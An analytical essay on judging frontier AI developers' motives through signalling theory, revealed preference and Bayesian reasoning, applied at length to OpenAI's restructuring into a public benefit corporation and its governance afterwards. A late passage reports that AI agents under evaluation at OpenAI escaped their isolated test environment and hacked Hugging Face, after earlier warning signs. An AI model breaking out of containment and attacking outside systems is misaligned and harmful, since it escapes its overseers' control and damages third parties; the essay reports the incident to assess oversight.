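# Inferring the motives of frontier AI developers from what they say and what they do

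## What it means to infer a company's motives

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. A group of researchers and executives left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, started in London in 2010 as DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023.

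All four companies have a stated mission, the purpose a company declares in its charter, filings and public statements. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, "benefits all of humanity". Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, quotes Anthropic's description of itself as building "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier". Google DeepMind wants "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and xAI wants to "understand the universe". None of these missions mentions money, though all four companies spend enormous amounts and compete hard to have the strongest model.

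Outsiders have plenty of material for judging whether an AI developer's stated mission is sincere or merely convenient. The natural place to start is what the company does when its mission conflicts with another interest, such as money or control. This conduct is hard to interpret, partly because a company is made up of many people and partly because sincere and insincere developers have reason to do many of the same things.

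### Which motive, and whose

Of the motives a developer might have, critics usually name money first. A second is control, since a person can give up a fortune and still insist on deciding what the most powerful systems do. A third is being first, since some researchers would want the credit for building a thinking machine whatever it paid. The other two fit the companies' stated missions. A developer may believe in AI's benefits and think that people die each year that the cures it could bring are delayed, or may fear that someone more careless will build it badly. Either belief can make a sincere person hurry, so haste alone is weak evidence of greed. Few people have just one of these five motives, but an outsider can hope to learn which one a developer gives up when two conflict.

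Founders, directors, staff and investors may each want something different. OpenAI's website used to promise that its directors owed their duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", according to *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (New York Times, 2023). In November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that they were failing in their responsibilities by endangering the company. Helen Toner, a director, answered that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Both were appealing to the same mission, and "what OpenAI wanted" depends on whom one counts as OpenAI. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) treats whether a message comes from the organization or from particular people inside it as a question to settle before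 interpreting anything a developer does.

A company may also come to behave like a profit-seeker over some years without anyone in it deciding to drop the mission. For example, a rival releases a model early, and the company shortens its tests a little to keep up. It has a sensible reason for this concession and for the next one. Staff who object leave, and people who mind less take their jobs. Competition between companies pushes in the same direction. Rosenstock points out that a signal of good intent that requires real sacrifice may be incompatible with competitive success. If so, the companies still at the frontier are disproportionately those that did not make that sacrifice.

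In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to crush them. One obstacle is what they call type shift. A country's decision-makers change, and so do the aims of those who stay, so even a truthful signal about today's intentions may be out of date by the time it matters. The same reasoning applies to companies.

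A company whose founder lied about its motives from the start can behave the same way in its tenth year as one whose motives gradually changed. Early private documents are unusually valuable for judging a founder's honesty, because only a dishonest founder's private statements would already differ from the public ones. A regulator deciding whether to trust the company next year may not much care whether the founder lied or the company's motives changed.

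### Cheap talk

A mission statement is, on its face, cheap talk, meaning a statement its maker can issue without direct penalty whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium (when neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone) the sender divides the possible truths into ranges and reveals only which range contains the actual one. The message can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

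A simple case shows why. Suppose a company's real concern for safety is a number *t*, which outsiders think equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and suppose the company would like them to believe *t* + *b*. It wants to look somewhat more careful than it is, though not absurdly so. An exact report cannot survive: the company would add *b*, outsiders would learn to subtract it, and the company would add more. A vague report can. Let the company say only "low" or "high", with a cut-off at *a*. Outsiders who hear "low" guess *a*/2, the middle of that block, and outsiders who hear "high" guess (1 + *a*)/2. A company exactly at the cut-off has to be indifferent between those guesses, so the belief it would most like, *a* + *b*, must be halfway between them:

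$$a+b=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{a}{2}+\tfrac{1+a}{2}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\tfrac12-2b$$

When *b* = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, so a claim of "high" concern rules out only the bottom three-tenths of the range. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero and talk conveys no information.

A frontier developer's claim to be careful probably carries little information, because both careful and careless AI companies gain when recruits, customers and legislators think them careful. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an employer who wants to put only able people in a demanding job. The job pays better, so every applicant wants it and would say "I am able", and the employer learns nothing from hearing it.

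Talk that carries no information is not evidence of lying, and it should leave an outsider's opinion unchanged. Farrell and Rabin also reject the view that cheap talk is always worthless, and they note that real people lie less than game theory suggests they should.

Lying can also carry a penalty, such as a lawsuit over a false statement in a securities filing. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses what happens when lies are penalised but senders still gain by exaggerating. Senders overstate, and many make the same highest claims. Four developers' missions, which invoke humanity or the universe, fit this pattern reasonably well.

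*Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?* (2019) offers some field evidence from eBay listings in 2005 and 2006 in which sellers promised to give part of the price to charity. Sellers whose promises couldn't be verified had lower quality ratings than those whose promises could, and their listings were less likely to sell. This comparison doesn't show that they were worse than sellers who promised nothing. But it does suggest that when an outside check is available, an AI company's choice to give only its word is informative.

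A company may tailor its statements to its audience. *What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?*, a 2024 opinion post, lists claims that it attributes to OpenAI and matches each to an audience: the company will probably own transformative AI (for recruits), it cares a lot about safety (for the public), and safety will not put it at a competitive disadvantage (for investors). At least one commenter doubted that OpenAI had made every claim on the list. Still, a rough test is whether a statement could hurt the company with the audience hearing it. By that test, telling investors that safety will lose them money is stronger evidence that a company cares about safety than telling the public that safety comes first.

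### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act or promise that is more expensive for an insincere sender than for a sincere one. The difference in expense does the work, and Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how with a small numerical example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Education of level *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive stay away from school if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and the more productive attend if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both hold when

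$$1<y^*<2.$$

If the education requirement is set at 0.5, everyone meets it, so a diploma doesn't show who is productive. If it is set at 3, no one tries to meet it. In between, education identifies the productive workers even though, in this example, it teaches them nothing.

For motives, write *C* for the cost of the signal and *B* for the benefit of being believed, with subscripts for the sincere and insincere sender. The signal separates them when

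$$C_{\text{sincere}}<B_{\text{sincere}}\quad\text{and}\quad C_{\text{insincere}}>B_{\text{insincere}}.$$

The condition doesn't depend on the total amount spent. If a cynical rival would also find it worthwhile to spend a hundred million dollars on safety research, that spending shows only that a company has the money. Turning down a lucrative contract is more promising as evidence, because a sincere company cares about whatever the refusal protects and so gets something in return for the lost revenue, while an insincere company gets only publicity.

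In Spence's job market, employers hire repeatedly, learn how productive each recruit was, and correct any mistaken beliefs about diplomas. We can't correct our beliefs about AI companies this way, because nobody has watched a series of companies acquire overwhelmingly powerful AI and then checked which early signals had predicted good behaviour.

Political scientists took up the idea to study threats and promises between states. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, separated tying hands, where a leader creates a penalty for backing down later, from sinking costs, where the leader incurs the cost at once, for instance by mobilizing troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's distinction combines two others: whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterward. Together, these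 give four types of signal. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then applied all four to AI.

| Type | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | AI example from *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who breaks the promise pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
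| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in more interpretable models |

Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the brief appeared. Altman complained to colleagues that it seemed to criticize OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Readers should keep Toner's position in mind. (Altman's remark also happens to be sound signalling theory, since criticism costs an insider more than it costs a stranger.)

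Each type of signal has a weakness when the sender is a company. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands only if somebody will punish a breach, and only as tightly as the wording allows. A testing facility is a sunk cost, but it is also useful to a software company. Imbrie and colleagues count the revenue Anthropic gave up by delaying Claude in 2022 as an installment cost, but a sender can often stop paying such costs. Quek observes that installments that can be stopped need some separate tying of hands to make them believable. Interpretable models, whose inner workings researchers can follow, are a reducible cost, but they may repay it by being easier to debug and sell, which a profit-seeker would also welcome. Patell and Guest suggest a cleaner reducible cost, in which the sender puts assets in escrow and recovers them only by keeping its word.

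Quek also tested which signals persuade people. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and each saw one type of signal at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs raised credibility only at 10, while reducible costs also raised it at 2. The experiment measured only whether people believed the signals, so the result is as useful to a company that wants to look sincere while giving up little as it is to the public.

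Patell and Guest give a more serious reason for doubt, at least about sunk costs. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from being trusted while it builds up its power, because it intends to use that power afterwards. It will therefore bear any sunk cost that the restrained state would. The second half of the separating condition fails because the insincere sender benefits more from being believed. The argument applies to developers to the extent that trust gets them time, talent and light regulation while they work towards something enormously valuable. It is weaker for a company that only wants steady profits, because a large enough cost would deter it from sending an insincere signal.

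Tying hands can fail because of what Patell and Guest call power shift, where a penalty that looks severe today may become trivial to an actor that has since acquired transformative technology. In their model, both types keep the promise exactly when the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the aggressive type's gain from doing so. The outsider then learns nothing about motive, because both types behave the same way. For many purposes that would be good enough, since sincerity matters less under a sufficiently strong legal constraint.

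Safety work can also bring an insincere company benefits that outsiders overlook. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) documents companies using technical measures, from AI evaluations to privacy tools, to shape regulation. In a consultation on the European Union's AI Act, Google argued for prioritizing privacy-enhancing technologies, and noted that this would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft's rules on datasets or to give direct access to the data. The privacy tools may be good, but even a firm with no interest in privacy would have had a reason to promote them.

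### What a choice reveals

Revealed preference is a method economists use to infer what someone wants from what they choose among the available options. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study consumers. For example, a shopper who can afford either apples or pears and takes apples reveals a preference for apples. Applying the method to AI developers means inferring their motives from their decisions rather than from their stated missions.

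The trouble is that a choice reflects beliefs as well as wants. Suppose a company releases a model whenever its gain *G* exceeds the harm it expects, weighted by how much it cares:

$$G>w\,p\,D$$

Here *D* is the size of a possible disaster, *p* is the company's own estimate of its probability, and *w* is the weight the company gives to harm that falls on other people. An observer who sees a release learns something about the product of *w* and *p*, but nothing about either one separately. A company that cares fully (*w* = 1) and puts the risk at 0.1% will make the same decisions as one that barely cares (*w* = 0.01) and puts the risk at 10%. The first is optimistic, perhaps foolishly so, while most people would call the second wicked. In practice *w* and *p* are not independent, because someone who stands to profit from a release has a strong incentive to believe the risk is low.

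Withholding a model is just as ambiguous. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to that date, but declined to release the model to the public because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defences. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, so delay is expensive and the decision looks like a preference for safety over revenue. It also reflects a belief that the model was dangerous, since an equally conscientious company that thought it harmless would have released it. Nor can this single decision rule out a commercial motive. An analysis from Fudan University treats Anthropic's defence work,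 its attention to cybersecurity and its policy advocacy as parts of a strategy to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position.

More decisions help less than one would hope. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the general problem of working backwards from behaviour to wants. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all of the agent's rationality and bias. (This *p* has nothing to do with the probability above.) The observer sees only the behaviour π. Their first theorem is that for every π and every *R* there is some planner with

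$$p(R)=\pi.$$

The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any set of wants, given a suitable theory of how the agent goes wrong. This is true even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that choosing the simplest of these theories does not solve the problem. For any sensible account of an agent, there is another of about the same complexity that reverses both the agent's goals and the way it pursues them. A company that pursues profit competently behaves exactly like one that hates profit and is perfectly incompetent at avoiding it. The behaviour does not rule out the second description. People reject it because they bring assumptions about how human beings usually reason, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some such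 assumption is necessary.

Those shared assumptions work well enough in everyday life that we can still judge people's motives despite the theorem. Judging motives becomes harder when observers' assumptions differ. Observers agree that executives don't always do the opposite of what would serve their goals, but they disagree about whether an intelligent person could honestly believe that the best way to protect the world from a dangerous technology is to build it.

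### The "better us" argument

The standard defence of that belief is that powerful AI will be built whether or not this company builds it, so a careful developer should be at the frontier. The argument also assumes that which developers lead affects how things turn out, and that this company is more careful than those that would take its place. Finally, it assumes that a company can stay at the frontier only with vast computing power and the best researchers, and so needs investors and successful products.

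A sincere developer who accepts all of this will act in many ways like a profit-seeker in the same market. Both will raise billions, train the largest models possible, release them soon after competitors do, seek influence in government, hire safety researchers and warn the public about reckless rivals. Safety research serves the profit-seeker too, because it attracts staff and reassures customers.

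This is the weak point in the advice at the end of *What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?*, which is to disregard what OpenAI says and look only at its actions. According to the post, those actions are what one would expect of a conventional high-growth startup. That may well be right, but a company following the "better us" argument would also operate very much like one. One commenter replied by citing a statement instead, Altman's 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman wrote that some months before OpenAI existed, when there was no company for it to promote, so it is decent evidence that the fear was real, but not evidence about what else Altman wanted.

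An outsider can think the argument is bad and still conclude that a founder sincerely believes it. The claim that somebody will build the technology anyway is partly self-fulfilling, because each careful company that joins the race gives the others another competitor to beat. Every developer can also claim to be more careful than the rest. But the others would not stop if one company abstained, and a frontier company can do research and set examples that an abstainer cannot.

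The useful evidence comes from situations in which the two kinds of developer would act differently. Suppose competitors offered a mutual slowdown that each could verify. The "better us" argument would give no reason to refuse, because its premise about rivals would no longer hold, but a profit-seeker who was ahead would still want to continue. Binding rules on every developer would also separate the two, as would opportunities to gain wealth or personal control beyond what the work requires, which the argument does not justify. Such situations don't come up often, and a company can usually say, sometimes truthfully, that the offer was not verifiable or the rule was badly drafted.

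### Weighing the evidence

Since no single fact settles the matter, an outsider needs a way to say how far each one should move them. Bayes' rule supplies it. Take two hypotheses, that the mission is sincere (*S*) and that it is merely convenient (*M*), and a piece of evidence *E*:

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(M\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(M)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid M)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis about motive than under the other. If a company would have done the same thing under either motive, the ratio is 1, and even impressive-looking evidence leaves the odds unchanged.

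The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 95% of sincere companies would issue a press release about their commitment to safety, and so would 90% of the others. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Now suppose 30% of sincere companies would refuse a very profitable contract that conflicts with their mission, and 5% of the others would. The ratio is then 0.30/0.05, or 6.

| Evidence (invented figures) | If sincere | If convenient | Likelihood ratio | Belief in sincerity, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
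|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 21% |
| Expensive refusal | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% | 60% |
| The same refusal, if it also wins valuable publicity | 30% | 15% | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| No refusal when the chance arose | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% | 16% |

The press release doesn't change anyone's estimate of whether the company is sincere. The refusal turns a sceptic into someone who leans towards trust, but this depends heavily on the assumption that only 5% of insincere companies would refuse. If publicity makes refusing attractive to three times as many of them, the refusal loses most of its force as evidence. Much of the disagreement about AI developers is about how likely an insincere company would have been to do the same thing. Taking the contract counts only mildly against the company, because in this example most sincere companies would have taken it too.

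Likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent once the motive is given. Ten press releases at 1.06 each would seem to raise a 50% belief above 60%, but they all come from one decision to have a communications department, so together they should count about as much as one. Two hypotheses are also too few, because a company whose founders were sincere but have since drifted fits neither. The same refusal may be strong evidence about the founders in the year they made it but weak evidence about the company five years later.

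The easiest mistake is to wait until a company has acted before choosing the percentages for how likely a sincere or a cynical company would be to act that way. If the company refused a contract, an admirer will then conclude that no cynical company could have refused it, and a critic will conclude that any cynical company would have. A pre-set test, which is a criterion for sincerity written down before the company acts, makes this mistake harder to make.

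## OpenAI's change from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's legal structure is a good place to start testing the company's sincerity, because it once limited what its leaders could do with their success. The founders set OpenAI up in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, which has no shareholders and must spend its money on its declared purpose. Anyone who later wanted investors to profit from OpenAI would have to change that structure first, and its leaders did so in 2019 and again in 2025. Outsiders can follow both changes unusually closely because American charities must publish annual tax filings and answer to state attorneys general.

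### From nonprofit to capped profit

In its first tax filings, OpenAI described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2017 the founders were privately discussing a for-profit company, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors. On its web page *Our structure*, OpenAI says it created the subsidiary to scale up research and deployment.

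The nonprofit's board ran the new subsidiary and had to put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, with the first investors limited to 100 times their investment. Any returns above the caps were to go to the nonprofit. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, a possibility OpenAI acknowledged when it advertised the caps as a way to use outsized profits from artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. It also reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit, and its agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft no rights to AGI.

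On December 27, 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a declared public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Ebrahim (2026), who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, notes that a PBC's board decides how to balance the two. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) gives the fullest comparison of the old structure, the proposal and the eventual outcome. Its publisher, Not For Private Gain, is a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, and opposed the plan from the start. Under the proposal, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would own shares, but with no more say than any other minority shareholder. Only shareholders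 could sue the PBC for neglecting its public benefit.

Two officials had the power to object: Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where it operates. Jennings had started a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Former employees also opposed the plan, in an open letter and a court brief.

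In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), this followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's announcement also made clear that it would remove the profit caps. The restructuring was completed on October 28, 2025, with the nonprofit becoming the OpenAI Foundation and the business becoming OpenAI Group PBC.

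### The proposal and the outcome

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Runs the whole company | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them; can halt a model's release |
| Caps on investors' returns | Yes | No mention; OpenAI confirmed their removal in May 2025 | None |
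| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Governance of AGI | For the nonprofit alone | No mention | No special right for the nonprofit |

The strongest of the new terms concerns safety. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security matters. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safety measures or halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee had this authority before the restructuring, so the memorandum preserved a restraint that the December proposal had put in doubt. On other matters, the directors may balance the mission against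 profit. Not For Private Gain objects that these include lobbying, where the two could easily conflict.

The Foundation's power to appoint the PBC's directors looks strong under the formal rules. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Because the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, removing a director without its support would have required the votes of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. The main weakness is that seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC board they appointed. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance".

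It's harder to say whether the nonprofit did well financially, because it exchanged a small stake and a claim on extreme profits for a much larger ordinary stake. A rough calculation shows what this means. Suppose OpenAI eventually pays out a total of *V* to everyone with a stake in it, and that under the caps investors and staff could have received at most *K*. Ignore the nonprofit's old 2% and its new warrant. Once *V* exceeded *K*, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *K* under the old terms, and it receives 0.26*V* under the new ones. These are equal when

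$$V-K=0.26V\quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\frac{K}{0.74}\approx1.35K.$$

The nonprofit gains from the new terms in ordinary outcomes, where payouts stay below that level. If payouts reached ten times *K*, it would get 26% of the total, compared with 90% under the old terms. OpenAI had designed the caps for such extraordinary outcomes. It hasn't disclosed the details of the caps, so outsiders can't calculate *K*.

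The warrant returns some of this by giving the Foundation more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant also gives the Foundation, which is supposed to stop dangerous releases, a financial reason to favour speed.

The nonprofit entirely lost its special role in governing AGI. Microsoft's rights now include AGI, so OpenAI can no longer withhold AGI from its largest investor, even if withholding it seems best for humanity. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, still contains a promise to stop competing with a careful, like-minded project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The California memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter, but the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation,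 where it would be legally binding.

### What management sought and what officials required

The December 2024 proposal is better evidence of what OpenAI's management wanted than the final structure is, because management wrote it before settling with anyone. It is still imperfect evidence, since management may have softened the plan to get it past Jennings, who had already begun her review, or asked for more than it expected to get, as an opening bid.

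OpenAI's defence is that its mission needed capital. In the December announcement, it argued that it had to raise far more than it had once imagined, and that investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares in a company with a more conventional structure. Taylor (2025), the chairman of OpenAI's board, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit's stake is worth and the more the nonprofit can give away. A sincere developer who accepted the "better us" argument could believe all of this. The need for capital explains the end of the profit caps well, because an investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival will want a good reason to accept capped ones.

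The need for capital is a weaker explanation for the proposal to end the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 OpenAI left the nonprofit with the power to appoint directors and halt releases, and it describes the result as a structure that lets it raise capital. So investors turned out not to need the nonprofit to give up everything that management had proposed to take from it. Management may have expected that they would. Only a year before the proposal, the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman without consulting investors, and some of them had probably asked for protection against a repeat.

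A management team that cared mostly about its own control could also have had reason to retreat in May. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board as a defence against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Because the two boards are nearly the same, the nonprofit's power over the PBC also protects the sitting directors and the executives they support from large shareholders. The retreat is therefore weak evidence of renewed devotion to the mission, even though it improved the structure.

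Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general extracted, and these are mainly evidence about the attorneys general. Some required little of OpenAI, such as keeping its headquarters in California and publishing a Charter that was already on its website. The duty to ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions could be expensive, but California can sue OpenAI for breaking the agreement. As in Patell and Guest's model of tied hands, keeping a promise under such a threat reveals little about motive. What OpenAI does when the agreement leaves it a choice is better evidence of its motives.

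### The mission in the tax filings

The restructuring also drew attention to a smaller change, in how OpenAI words its mission. American nonprofits describe their mission each year in a tax filing, and Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's filings from 2016 onward. In the early filings, OpenAI wanted to help the world build safe AI technology and to share its plans openly. It dropped the promise of openness in the 2018 filing. For 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", still unconstrained by a need for financial return. In the 2024 filing, which became public in November 2025, OpenAI shortened this to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", removing both "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

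Critics have objected to the omission of "safely". Ebrahim told Fortune that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission mentions it. But OpenAI had used almost the same short version in its Charter since 2018. The certificate of incorporation, not the tax filing, defines the nonprofit's legal purpose, and the attorneys general required OpenAI to leave the mission in the certificate unchanged. In October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice still described that mission as including the technology's "safe development and distribution". OpenAI had also just accepted an enforceable duty to put safety before shareholders, which matters more than whether the tax filing includes the word "safely".

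A company might shorten the text sincerely, to tidy its paperwork, or cynically, to lower expectations, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The removal of the phrase about financial return is a little more interesting because it followed a real change. After the restructuring, the nonprofit owned a quarter of a company built to earn returns, so it was honest to delete the phrase and would have been misleading to keep it, whatever one thinks of the restructuring itself.

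### Whether nonprofit form changes behaviour

All this assumes that legal form affects what an organization does. The economist Mark Duggan tested that assumption on hospitals in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000). In California, nonprofit, for-profit and public hospitals treat similar patients in the same cities. In the early 1990s the state began making large extra payments to hospitals where poor patients made up more than roughly 25% of the caseload. This gave some hospitals much more to gain than others from admitting poor patients, and Duggan compared how the three types responded.

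Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals responded to the payments as strongly as for-profit ones. Both attracted poor patients whose public insurance now made them profitable, many of them from public hospitals, and both continued to avoid the uninsured. They also put the new revenue largely into financial assets instead of better care. If nonprofit managers had cared more about the poor than other managers did, money should have swayed them less, and they should have spent more of the windfall on care. Public hospitals behaved differently because they had little to gain, not because they were more altruistic. The local governments that owned them cut their own subsidies by almost a dollar for each extra dollar that came in. Duggan found no sign that the extra spending had improved the health of the poor.

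Nonprofit status was almost no help in predicting how these hospitals' managers would respond to money. That result doesn't transfer directly to OpenAI, because Duggan studied reactions to a payment, and an AI company's nonprofit board matters most on the rare occasion when it has to refuse one. The old OpenAI board did use its independence in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, a chief executive whom investors wanted to keep. A board that answered to those investors would have been very unlikely to do the same. But Altman was back within days, because staff and investors still had power over the company despite its legal form. Duggan's study is a reason to expect little from nonprofit status alone, and to look at who has the power to block which decisions and whether they ever use it.

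### A test written in advance

In November 2025, days after the restructuring, the group Not For Private Gain published five indicators, set in advance, of whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. The group's September 2026 assessment, Not For Private Gain (2026), was organized around the attorneys general's terms but covered most of the same issues.

| Indicator from November 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
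|---|---|
| Directors on both boards take their two loyalties seriously | No public account of how they do so; two directors who joined in July sit on both boards |
| A new, independent nonprofit director with relevant expertise | Paul Christiano joined on September 9, after the assessment |
| An independent and qualified chief executive for the nonprofit | None at the time of the assessment |
| Staff and resources for the SSC | No public evidence of any dedicated staff |
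| Better public transparency | The document defining the SSC's powers was still secret, and OpenAI had not yet published a report on its mission |

OpenAI did better on the attorneys general's terms. Of 20 commitments, Not For Private Gain rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", which mostly means that nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: to consider only the mission in safety decisions, to give the nonprofit enough resources, and to have a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board. It rated one, to reduce risks to teenagers and others, as partly met. The remaining three were uncertain or not yet due.

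The best evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that at other times its requests for more information had delayed a release. He also said that nobody had pushed back. A witness under oath can be punished for lying, so his testimony is stronger evidence than a press release. It shows that the committee does more than approve what management proposes. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether this happened before or after the restructuring. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter much.

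OpenAI faced a harder test that summer, when AI agents it was evaluating escaped from their isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. On June 27 OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious behaviour by the agents to these tests, but advised that the tests did not need to stop. When agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

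According to Not For Private Gain, this calls into question whether OpenAI considers only the mission in safety decisions. It may, but the staff could have restarted the tests because they were hurrying for commercial reasons or because they thought the danger was small, and the decision alone doesn't show which. The episode is stronger evidence about the quality of OpenAI's oversight than about its motives. Nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, and the California attorney general's office has opened its own.

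The missing staff may be better evidence of motive. SSC members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the PBC must provide any staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, without charge, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. So if the SSC lacks staff, the directors have either not asked for them or not insisted, and a lack of money or legal power can't excuse them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Someone who thinks of the nonprofit that way would see little need to staff its oversight committee.

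The Foundation was slow to start making grants. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of a stake in OpenAI by then worth nearly $200 billion. American law would require it to spend about 5% if it were a private foundation. Altman has said that he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Somebody who believed this and wanted the Foundation to prepare the world for it would presumably be in a hurry. But new foundations need time to hire good people, and shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash.

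The directors' independence is another weak spot. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras. OpenAI lists D'Angelo as an independent director. The memorandum lets the PBC's board decide which outside interests could compromise a director's judgment. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

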